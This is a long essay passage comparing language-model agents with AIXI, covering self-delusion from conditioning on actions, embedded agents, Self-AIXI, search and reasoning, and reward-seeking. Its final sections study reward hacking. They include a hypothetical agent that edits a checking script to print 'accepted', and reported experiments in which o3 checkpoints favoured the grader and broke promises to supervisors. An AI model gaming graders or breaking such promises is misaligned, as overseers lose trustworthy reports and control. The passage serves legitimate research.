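A larger model or more transcripts of the same kind would not help, because the predictor is already optimal for its data. The error shrinks when the text includes what the demonstrator knew. If the transcripts included the crash report, the two formulas would give the same result. A coding agent that has the relevant files in its context is therefore less prone to this error than one that imitates people who relied on unwritten knowledge.

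*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses a paper's author is called Maxwell and then continues as if this were established, because people who name an author usually know the name. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in recent models. Researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning about a grid puzzle, stating that a second look at the grid had shown its second-choice move to be correct. That move became the model's first choice every time when its confidence had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when its confidence had been at least 95%. People who write such a sentence have usually taken a second look, but the model had not. Because the researchers wrote the sentence, the result is only indirect evidence about how models treat text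 they generate themselves.

### Training that removes the error

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training. At each step, the model draws an action, and the expert, who knows $\theta$, reveals what they would have done. The training program penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, then discards that action and continues from the model's own. It also trains the model to predict the percept that follows its action.

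This works because the actions in the training histories now come from a policy that doesn't know $\theta$, so they carry no information about it. In the repair example, "accepted" follows "repair A" 60% of the time instead of always, so a network that minimises log loss predicts "accepted" with probability 0.6. Ortega and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the optimal solution, its predictions converge to those that treat past actions as set.

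Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough. If the recorded engineer repaired B and the model repairs A instead, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another transcript that begins with "repair A" doesn't show this either, because in that transcript the fault was in A.

Training on the model's own runs, with their real outcomes, also removes the error and needs no expert. Douglas and colleagues tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were always the same and five were random, and the experts in the training data knew the whole code. After setting the last switches, a small transformer trained on the experts' games predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for them. Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, marked its failures, and trained it on the results. The divergence between its predicted and true chances of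 success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, although its accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

So a model can lose its delusions without becoming a better planner. Suppose a model imitates the engineers and correctly predicts that repairing A has a 60% chance of success. It still makes a repair immediately, without testing first, because the engineers never needed to test.

Reinforcement learning on a language model also uses runs in which the model acts and the environment responds, but it usually trains the model only on the tokens the model wrote. Training can therefore change the model's actions without correcting its predictions of the environment's responses. If the repair agent sometimes tests first, those runs receive a reward of 1, while immediate repairs receive 0.52 on average, so training makes testing more likely. The model may still give "accepted" a probability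 of 1 after an untested repair.

The outcomes have to come from the environment. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output goes into the next training corpus as ordinary text, retraining only confirms its errors. They also recommend treating a token the model wrote as a different symbol from the same token written by someone else. The markers that separate the model's turns from the user's make this possible, but the model can learn what the difference implies only from data in which it wrote its own turns.

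A predictor can be just as wrong about its own future actions. In a game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and a developer asks it to generate a winning game. Three diamonds account for 1/8 of all games, and winning games that start with hearts for 1/4, so the model starts with diamonds only a third of the time. If it did start with diamonds, it would choose diamonds twice more and win, but its first move is based on random players, who usually wouldn't.

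If the developer repeatedly retrains the model on its own winning games, the probability of starting with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this leads to an optimal policy in any finite decision problem of this kind, provided the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

### A universal predictor of complete histories

These failures come from training data in which the actors knew more than the model or played worse. To see whether a universal predictor would avoid them, suppose we apply Solomonoff induction to complete histories, treating actions and percepts as one sequence, and take its probability for each percept given everything before it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call an agent that plans with these probabilities joint AIXI. It is the ideal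 counterpart of a model that has learned from whole transcripts and then plans with its predictions.

They test the predictor on perhaps the simplest possible environment, one that repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as the percept. Write $\xi_U$ for the joint predictor and $\xi$ for AIXI's mixture over environments. They prove that there is an infinite sequence of actions $a_1a_2\dots$ for which

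$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\xi_U(a_t\mid a_1a_1\dots a_{t-1}a_{t-1}\,a_t)\;\to\;0,\qquad\text{while}\qquad \xi(a_1\dots a_n\mid a_1\dots a_n)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\text{copy})}$$

In the bound on the right, "copy" stands for this environment. The bound holds for every $n$, so AIXI's predictions must approach certainty. The product on the left goes to zero because the joint predictor keeps falling clearly short of certainty, however long the pattern has lasted.

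This happens because the actions affect the weights. In AIXI's mixture, a hypothesis such as "the percept copies the action" doesn't have to predict actions, so no action can count against it. In the joint mixture, every hypothesis must also predict the actions, and it gains weight when it predicts them well, even if it predicts percepts badly. An adversary can therefore choose actions that keep favouring hypotheses with bad predictions of the next percept.

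A second theorem narrows down what those predictions are. The probabilities that $\xi_U$ gives to the next symbol sum to less than one because some programs stop printing. If one rescales them to sum to one, the joint predictor does learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. The missing probability therefore belonged to programs that print the latest action and then stop, not to programs that print a wrong percept.

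A language model's next-token probabilities always add up to one, so it doesn't have this failure. The action sequence is also incomputable and chosen to do harm, and Wyeth and Hutter say that joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself. The theorems are therefore little evidence that language models predict percepts badly. They do undermine one argument for the AIXI comparison, because a model could be close to Solomonoff induction on transcripts and still lack the guarantees of AIXI's environment model. Suwandi draws the same lesson. Wyeth and Hutter think their positive result probably fails for noisy environments, but this is an open question.

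The two predictors agree, up to a constant factor, if the agent and the environment are independent under the prior, since an action then carries no information about the environment. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that they are never independent under a universal prior over complete histories. A program that uses the same routine for the agent and for something in its environment is shorter than one with two separate routines, so the prior gives it more weight.

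### Agents among their own hypotheses

AIXI is defined as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game. Its hypotheses are environments that a computer can simulate or at least approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that. Its hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI agent, and the theorem that its predictions converge doesn't apply in such a world. Adding the agent to its own list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the longer list changes the agent's predictions and so its behaviour, and the new agent may again be missing from the list.

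The set of hypotheses needs to contain the agents that reason with it. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano built such a set in 2015 by giving programs access to a reflective oracle. This device answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", including questions about programs that use the same oracle.

Letting a program ask the oracle about its own output seems to invite a paradox. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer will be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold $p$ in the question, which here is ½. If it answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability ½, so the random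 answer is allowed.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. Later work showed that a self-revising program can approach one in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter note that no one has shown as much for exact AIXI. With a reflective oracle, a program in the hypothesis class can plan, so the agent can belong to the class.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses this to study agents that predict themselves. Their hypotheses are whole universes, programs that generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and they update on both. The main results are:

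- If the agent gives positive weight to the actual universe, itself included, then its predictions of both percepts and its own actions converge to the true probabilities along the history that occurs.
- With a reflective oracle, there is an embedded version of AIXI that satisfies this condition in every environment that a program with the oracle can generate, including environments that contain other agents of the same kind.
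- There is also a universal predictor that weighs all programs of a certain kind that can consult that same predictor. It is closer in spirit to Solomonoff induction than a reflective oracle is, but it supports only agents that plan a limited number of steps at a time.
- An agent that always plans a fixed number of steps and relies on its self-prediction beyond them can fail to reach the best policy under its own beliefs, even if it gives weight to the actual universe. The proof uses a specially chosen universal computer.

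These agents deliberately condition on their own actions, the practice that produced the delusions above. The clearest argument for it comes from a game between an agent and its exact copy. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other gets 0. If the agent treats its choice as independent of the copy's, and the copy cooperates with probability $p$, then cooperating earns $2p$ on average and defecting earns $1+2p$, so the agent defects. If it conditions on its choice, it predicts that the copy will choose the same, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

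Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is rational, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. But the agent correctly predicts that the copy will choose as it does. Its prediction that an untested repair will succeed is false, because a repair matches the fault only when someone who has read the crash report makes it. An embedded agent with positive weight on the actual universe would see its repairs fail and shift its weight to universes in which it hadn't known the fault.

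### Which ideal a language model resembles

A model pretrained on transcripts predicts more like the self-predicting agents than like AIXI. It assigns probabilities to both actions and percepts, and its own tokens change what it predicts next. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents its agents as an idealised model of agents built on such networks. One reason it gives for conditioning on actions is that these networks estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

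This resemblance isn't enough for the theorems to apply. They require positive weight on a universe that contains the agent, and pretraining text mostly describes people, not the model. Training on the model's own runs helps, but each round also changes the model, so the data always describe a slightly earlier version. This is a practical form of the regress that reflective oracles solve exactly. Reinforcement learning also usually trains the model only on its action tokens, in which case nothing keeps its predictions of percepts accurate as its behaviour changes.

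Both ideals, AIXI and the embedded agent, use their predictions to find the action with the highest expected reward. A pretrained language model instead draws its action from its prediction of what the text's author would do next. An embedded agent that chose this way would keep acting as its hypotheses predicted, whether or not those actions earned reward.

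## Planning by search and planning by habit

AIXI chooses each action by evaluating every possible future up to its planning horizon. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible percepts at each step, a horizon of 20 steps contains $10^{40}$ futures. A language model produces each token with one pass through its network. The pass takes more computation when the context is longer, but not when the decision is harder.

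This difference doesn't refute the comparison by itself, because two agents can choose the same actions in different ways. A chess player who has memorised an opening plays the same moves as one who works them out at the board. Training might likewise store the results of search in a model's weights. But a memorised opening doesn't help once the opponent plays something new, whereas AIXI's search works the same way after any history. The comparison therefore depends partly on how well an agent can act from habit, and whether it can search when habit fails.

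### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that replaces nearly all of AIXI's search with predictions of its own behaviour. The agent, Self-AIXI, has the same mixture $\xi$ over environments as AIXI. It adds a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which predicts its own next action. After each action, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the policies that had made the action probable:

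$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_\pi\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \omega(\pi\mid hae)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\big[r+\gamma V(hae)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V(hae)$ is the reward it expects if $\zeta$ chooses every later action. The expectimax equation has the same shape, but there $V$ assumes the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI maximises once per decision. It still has to average over possible futures, but only for a single way of behaving, which is usually easier to estimate.

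Suppose the repair agent faces a long series of bugs and can take two actions on each. Repairing A immediately is worth 0.6. The value of testing depends on what the agent expects itself to do with the result. If its self-model assigns probability 0.7 to repairing the function the test identifies, testing is worth 0.7, so the agent tests. When the result arrives, the maximising step picks the identified function, because that repair is certain to succeed. The self-model learns from this, and the value of testing rises towards 1.

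If the self-model starts at 0.5 instead, testing appears to be worth only 0.5. The agent repairs A immediately every time and never observes itself using a test result, so it may never correct the mistake. AIXI would test from the start because it assumes it will make the best choice later.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes how habit and search can build on each other. An agent that searches $k$ steps ahead, and assumes it will act from habit after that, gradually learns to predict the choices its search produces. Its habits are then as good as $k$ steps of planning, so searching another $k$ steps gives it an effective planning depth of $2k$, and repeating the process extends the depth further. MuZero, a program that learned to play board games without being given the rules, improves in a similar way.

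Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI in the following sense:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{S}_\xi(h_{<t})\big]\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

$V^{*}_\xi$ is the reward AIXI would expect from that history onwards and $V^{S}_\xi$ is the reward to expect from Self-AIXI, both according to $\xi$. The average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment. The proof makes three assumptions:

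- The true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.
- The class of policies in $\zeta$ includes Self-AIXI's own policy.
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Call the gap between AIXI's expected reward and the agent's its shortfall. The expected shortfall after the worst available action may exceed the expected shortfall after the agent's own action only by a factor smaller than $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, that allows about 1%.

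*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class that satisfies the second assumption, using the reflective oracles described in the previous section. It also corrects an equation in the original paper that failed to update the self-model on the action being considered. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the third assumption holds except in exotic cases, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments. The repair agent that never tests shows why the proof needs some such assumption, since its self-model is wrong only about situations it avoids.

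Even with all three assumptions, the theorem is weaker than it sounds because it compares the two agents only from the same history onwards. If Self-AIXI falls into a trap early on, the difference is zero, since AIXI could do no better from inside the trap. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

Catt and colleagues tested the idea on five of the small problems that Veness and colleagues had used for Monte Carlo AIXI. Both versions of the agent learned with context trees and ran 500 simulations per decision. Beyond the edge of the search tree, the original picked random actions, while the new version sampled from a learned prediction of its own actions. After 10,000 steps, the self-predicting version received more reward per step in three problems: 1.08 against −1.0 in the cheese maze, 0.5 against −0.29 in Tiger, and 0.24 against 0 in the 4 × 4 grid. The two versions did not differ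 significantly in Kuhn poker or rock-paper-scissors.

Both versions searched, so the experiment shows that habit can improve search but doesn't show that it can replace search. Each result comes from a single run, and the baseline may be weak. When Veness and colleagues tested the original agent, it played the cheese maze almost optimally after a quarter as many steps, perhaps because it explored much more at first.

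A pretrained language model resembles $\zeta$, but it samples the next action from its predictions without a maximising step. Reinforcement learning improves the model's habits during training, and the deployed model then acts on them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this training typically uses the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for the policy. Self-AIXI also uses its predictor to work out the consequences of each action before it acts. A language model can do something similar if a program searches over its predictions, if the model writes out its reasoning, or if its network has learned to look ahead internally.

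### Tree search over a model's predictions

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of chess and three other games, as described in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. The model can write the position that results from a move, and it can list the legal moves in a position with an estimated chance of winning for each. For chess, it learned these estimates from Stockfish, a leading chess program.

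A separate program then runs Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Monte Carlo AIXI uses. In chess, it searches positions that the model predicts, without consulting the rules, and scores the branches by the model's estimated winning chances. Each simulation requires a call to the model. The table gives playing strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

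| Simulations per move | Chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

From 100 simulations upwards, each doubling adds about 50 rating points. The ratings are approximate because Schultz and colleagues calibrated them to fast games, which the searching agents would be too slow to play. The model without search plays the move it rates highest, a single maximising step much like Self-AIXI's. A plain tree search with 100 simulations, random play beyond the tree and no learned estimates was rated only 805. So habit contributed far more to playing strength than search did, though much of that habit came from Stockfish, which searches extensively.

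Ordinary text has no engine like Stockfish to score the branches. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (Zhang, Hong and Yu, 2025) adds a second output to the network and trains it to predict, from a partial answer, the reward for the finished one. The search generates several short continuations, extends each in several ways, and follows the branch with the best predicted reward. Its answers won 79.7% of comparisons with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

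With four continuations at each of three levels, the search covers 64 branches. Because it generates them in parallel, the answer takes only about three times as long, but the hardware still computes every branch. Standard tree search with a separate reward model is much slower, so developers usually search over whole sentences or blocks of code instead of tokens.

A single answer involves no unknown percepts, so this search only has to maximise. For an agent with tools, the tree would also have to include the computer's possible outputs. The search would then be close in form to AIXI's, with the language model in place of the universal mixture. But a planner can favour plans that score well only because of errors in its model, such as the false certainty about untested repairs described in the previous section.

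### Reasoning tokens

A model can also carry out the search by writing it in its own context. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) describes a model looking for the largest zero of $x^3+5x^2-74x+120$. It tries $x=1$ and gets 52, tries $x=-1$ and gets 198, then tries $x=2$ and gets 0. It uses that zero to factor the polynomial and finds that the largest zero is 5. The candidates in this search are possible zeros, the model scores them by arithmetic, and each step uses tokens.

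Schultz and colleagues trained a version of their chess model to search systematically within a single response. It writes out the best moves, the positions they lead to, the value of the replies and a final choice, using its own estimates to score the branches. It wrote a search tree of the requested shape for 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and its playing strength rose with the number of tokens it used. In one position, its first choice was not a winning move, but it found the only winning move after following three lines one step further.

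Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, treat reasoning tokens as actions that change only the agent's internal state and earn no reward. They prove that an optimal policy never takes such an action when the discount factor is below 1. If the agent reasons for $k$ steps and then acts, it would do better to take the same action immediately and avoid the discount of $\gamma^k$. AIXI would also gain nothing from these actions, since it already has the result of every calculation.

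A policy that is not yet optimal can gain from reasoning. Let $v(s,\tau)$ be the reward expected in environment state $s$ with internal state $\tau$, and let $q(s,\tau,a)$ be the value of acting immediately with action $a$. Suppose a thought would change $\tau$ to $\tau'$. An idealised form of reinforcement learning selects the thought only if

$$\gamma\,v(s,\tau')>q(s,\tau,a)\quad\text{for every external action }a$$

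A thought is useful if it moves the agent into an internal state from which its existing policy does better. If reasoning raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.99 per token, the reasoning is worthwhile for up to 58 tokens. With a discount factor of 0.999, the limit is 587 tokens.

To check whether pretrained models meet this condition, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. Every model did better when the prompt included the partial sums. One model with 7 billion parameters went from 5% correct to 96%, and another from 0% to 49%. The experiment shows that the right intermediate text helps a great deal, but the researchers supplied that text, and a model that has to produce its own may make mistakes.

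They also trained a small transformer to walk to either of two corners of a grid, depending on a symbol in its context. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for visiting both corners in order. It learned to write the first symbol, walk to that corner, write the second symbol and walk to the other. This is planning without search, since the agent compared no alternatives and used its own context to activate skills it already had. Without the symbols, the pretrained agent learned the task much more slowly.

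### Lookahead inside the network

A network might also plan ahead within the forward pass that produces a single token. This would add no tokens, but the number of layers would limit how many sequential steps it could compute.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from games. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews work on Leela Chess Zero, a chess network in which researchers found representations of the best moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. Hanna and Corrado describe other researchers' work on a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network had learned to propose identifiable candidate sequences of moves internally and evaluate them.

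The evidence for language models is less complete. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* also covers experiments with probes, simple predictors trained on a network's internal activity. In GPT-2, a probe could partly predict the token four places ahead, but only from some layers. Another experiment found little information about future tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. The researchers chose in advance how far ahead each probe would predict, so these results don't show how far ahead the models plan.

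*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly a model's processing of a prompt was related to its internal states at later tokens. For strings generated by a formal grammar, the relation was strongest for the first few tokens and then faded. For path-finding problems, where an early wrong turn can ruin the whole route, the relation stayed fairly strong further ahead. So how far ahead a network looks seems to depend on what its training task requires.

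A probe can find information about a later token even if the network never compared two possible continuations, because that information may also be useful for the current token. Circuit tracing, which follows how parts of a network influence one another, can provide better evidence. *ParaScopes* (2025) counts it among the strongest evidence for planning and cites a 2025 study that used it to show a model planning ahead in poems. Choosing words for a poem in advance falls far short of working out the consequences of a command in an unfamiliar computer system. For most of these results in language models, nobody has identified a set of alternatives or what scores them.

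### The cost of thinking

AIXI's equation contains no term for computation. A language model uses time for every token of reasoning, and fills a limited context that it also needs for the task. Levin search, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, is an older ideal that does count time. It applies to problems where a checker can recognise a correct answer. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each a share of the running time proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. If a program of length $\ell$ finds the answer in $T$ steps, the search takes at most about

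$$2^{\ell}\,T$$

steps. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this is about a billion. For a 100-bit program, it is about $10^{33}$. AIXI weighs programs by length alone, but in Levin search, one more bit of length costs as much as doubling the running time.

Achille and Soatto replace the programs with a language model's possible reasoning traces. If a successful trace has $T$ tokens and the model gives it probability $p$, they define the time needed to find it as $T/p$. They use this ratio because a lucky guess shortens a trace but also makes it less probable. A search that always extends the partial trace with the lowest ratio of length to probability finds the solution after visiting at most $2T/p$ partial traces.

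This connects log loss to search time. The model's total loss on the trace is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so each bit of improvement halves the time. Suppose training reduces the loss on a successful 1,000-token trace from 0.05 bits per token to 0.02. The total falls from 50 bits to 20, and the search becomes $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times faster. In general,

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up})=\text{loss before training}-\text{loss after training}$$

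Achille and Soatto interpret the right-hand side as the information that the training data share with the solution. In their account, learning only speeds up the search for a solution that brute force would eventually find anyway. Habit is then a way of storing the results of past searches, so a model that plans mostly by habit may be using limited computation well.

The formula follows almost directly from the definition of search time, so it holds for good and bad models alike and is not evidence that language models are close to the best possible solver. It also accounts for only one successful trace. If many traces succeed, one can restart failed attempts instead. If a quarter of attempts succeed within 10,000 tokens, stopping each attempt at that length and restarting takes at most 40,000 tokens on average. The theory implies that about 100,000 training tokens are enough for reasoning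 traces of 10,000 tokens, which Achille and Soatto acknowledge is far too low for training from scratch.

The universal prior plays a very different role in this account than in AIXI. If solutions came from the universal prior, past solutions would almost never share much information with a new one, so learning could hardly speed up the search. More generally, the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the tasks. Learning helps most when many tasks reuse the same facts and methods. A model with limited computation depends on such shortcuts, which AIXI doesn't need because its computation is unlimited.

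Achille and Soatto also argue that more computation can reduce the need to learn. An agent with unlimited time could play perfect chess by searching every line, without having learned anything about the game. They call this the "savant" regime and expect, based on theory rather than measurement, that models will approach it if training rewards only correct answers while time budgets keep growing. To prevent this, they propose penalising time during training, which many developers of reasoning models already do to save money.

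With a time penalty, an agent can also calculate when to stop reasoning. Suppose another stretch of reasoning incurs a penalty of 0.05 and has a 25% chance of producing an answer worth 1, and otherwise produces nothing. If the best answer so far is worth $z$, the expected gain is $0.25(1-z)$, which equals the penalty when $z=0.8$. The agent should continue if its best answer is worth less than that. To apply this rule, a model must also learn to forecast how much further reasoning would help.

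All of this assumes that the agent can check candidate answers without consequences. The repair agent can try a hundred repairs on a copy of the program and keep one that passes the tests, but if it tries a hundred commands on a live database, one of them may delete the data. On the database, it has to predict what each command will do before running any of them, and neither Levin search nor a faster version of it provides those predictions.

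## Whether trained models pursue reward

AIXI receives a reward in every percept and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. A deployed language model normally receives no reward. In the usual setup, the scores that changed its weights during training never appeared in its context either. Its context may contain test results or a user's complaint, but these are observations that tended to accompany high or low scores in training, not rewards.

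### Reward as an input and reward as a cause

The basic reinforcement learning update, described earlier, uses the score only as a multiplier. If a run scores $R$ and the average run scores $b$, the training program changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{run})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. When the average is 0.4, a run that scores 1 becomes more probable and a run that scores 0 becomes less probable. The formula doesn't require the network to represent the score or to prefer a higher one.

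One repair agent might look for the faulty function and fix it, while another does whatever makes the message "accepted" appear. If only a correct repair produces the message in training, both agents behave the same way and earn the same scores. If a user then deploys them on a system where one command edits the checking script so that it always prints "accepted", the first agent ignores the command and the second runs it. AIXI would also run it if it had learned that reward comes with the message and expected this to continue.

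The AI safety researcher Alex Turner based an argument on this difference in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active just before it, which were about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any computations about it. On this argument, reward shapes an agent's behaviour, and the agent could come to pursue reward, but training on reward doesn't guarantee that it will.

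*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case that fits Turner's argument. Developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. Any policy is optimal for some reward, so this agent maximises some reward, but not the one the developers used.

One participant in the discussion under Wyeth's March 2026 essay on AIXI and safety replied to Turner. The participant accepted that today's models don't receive reward as they run, but expected this to change as companies build models that work on longer tasks and keep learning. Such a model's weights might be updated many times during a single task, and the model could detect from the updates how well it is doing. Developers could also write the reward into its context. Reward would then be a percept,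 as in AIXI, leaving open whether the model would pursue it. The participant thought a competent system probably would, because developers will have trained it for reward, and almost nothing else, across a very wide range of tasks. The participant also asked why a new situation should disrupt a system's objective but not its skills. If a change of date could switch its goal, one might expect the same change to ruin its abilities.

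This comparison between goals and skills is weaker than it looks, because errors in skills are easier to correct. When a model's programming skills fail, its programs stop working and the errors show up in its context, but nothing corrects a wrong objective unless somebody is still scoring the model's work. The reply is therefore stronger for the continually learning agents that AIXI Labs has in mind than for a model with fixed weights. Varied training also helps only if it includes cases where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the reward lead to different behavior. Moving the coin is enough to expose an agent that runs to the right, but "make the tests pass" and "get a high score" may lead to the same behavior on a million coding tasks.

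AIXI can fail in a similar way. It has to learn how rewards arise. If its prior gives too much weight to a false hypothesis, it may act on that hypothesis for a very long time. Its objective would still be total reward, but an observer might well conclude that it had the wrong goal.

### Which traits training makes common

Whether varied training favours reward-seeking is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's runs have some trait, such as reasoning about the grader (the automated process that scores the runs). Runs with the trait score $\bar R_1$ on average and the others score $\bar R_0$. If a small update multiplies the probability of each run by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta R}$, the fraction changes by about

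$$\Delta p\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\text{trait})=\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar R_1-\bar R_0)$$

This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. With $p=0.1$, $\eta=0.5$, and average scores of 0.7 for runs with the trait and 0.5 for runs without it, the trait spreads from 10% of runs to about 10.9%.

The equation contains only a covariance, so a trait can spread without causing any of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy in which each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward and a trait that the reward function ignored. The trait became more common during training when it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. If no action had the trait, its frequency couldn't change. So if a model talks about its grader more as training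 continues, it may be because careful runs happen to include such talk. Researchers have to intervene on the talk to find out whether it affects reward.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, offers a general framework for measuring such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. The less likely the model is before training to reason about reward, the more varied the training must be for such reasoning to prevail. The boundary between training where it prevails and training where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

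A simple calculation gives a line of this kind. Under the basic algorithm, a rare strategy gains strength only when the model happens to try it, so the time it needs to become common is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is its starting probability. A skill that is useful in only one of $n$ environments gets practice in only $1/n$ of the runs, so it takes $n$ times as long. If both strategies earn the same advantage in reward, the general one wins the race when

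$$p_{\text{general}}>\frac{p_{\text{local}}}{n}$$

If the local skills start at 1% and reward-seeking at 0.01%, reward-seeking wins once there are more than 100 environments. If reward-seeking starts at 0.001% instead, the threshold rises to 1,000 environments.

This argument isn't specific to reward-seeking. One reader of *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Another noted that the result depends on how well reward-seeking transfers between environments compared with how easily a model learns the skills specific to each one. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, where the strategies a model explores first can affect what reinforcement learning teaches it. Developers influence those strategies through pretraining and fine-tuning, so two companies could use the same rewards and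 end up with models that pursue different things.

The theory therefore makes reward-seeking plausible but does not show that any particular model seeks reward. It also concerns only how often a trait appears in a model's runs, whereas an AIXI-like objective would require the model to compare its options by the total reward it expects from each.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

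Højmark and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves like one that acts to help its user as long as the grader and user agree, so the researchers intervened to make the grader and user disagree.

Telling the model what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that described the grader's preferences but never showed a model acting on them.

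They also had to give somebody else the opposite preference. Otherwise a model that learned that the grader likes a certain style might adopt it because it assumed that users like it too. For each comparison, they made two copies of the model. One learned that the grader prefers a certain feature (double quotation marks in code, for instance) and that another authority prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the feature in a fraction $p_1$ of its answers and the second in a fraction $p_2$, the measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

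$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means the model favours the grader. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. To check the method, the researchers first trained three models, each to please one authority. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, where it still showed a slight lean towards the grader.

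The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew during training, while its preferences among the others changed little. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

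Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
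| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The documents didn't teach the late checkpoint to break promises, since it had broken them about as often before it read any. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. It then kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the other documents said that the company's leadership preferred completion. A second test, in which a model had to decide whether to falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

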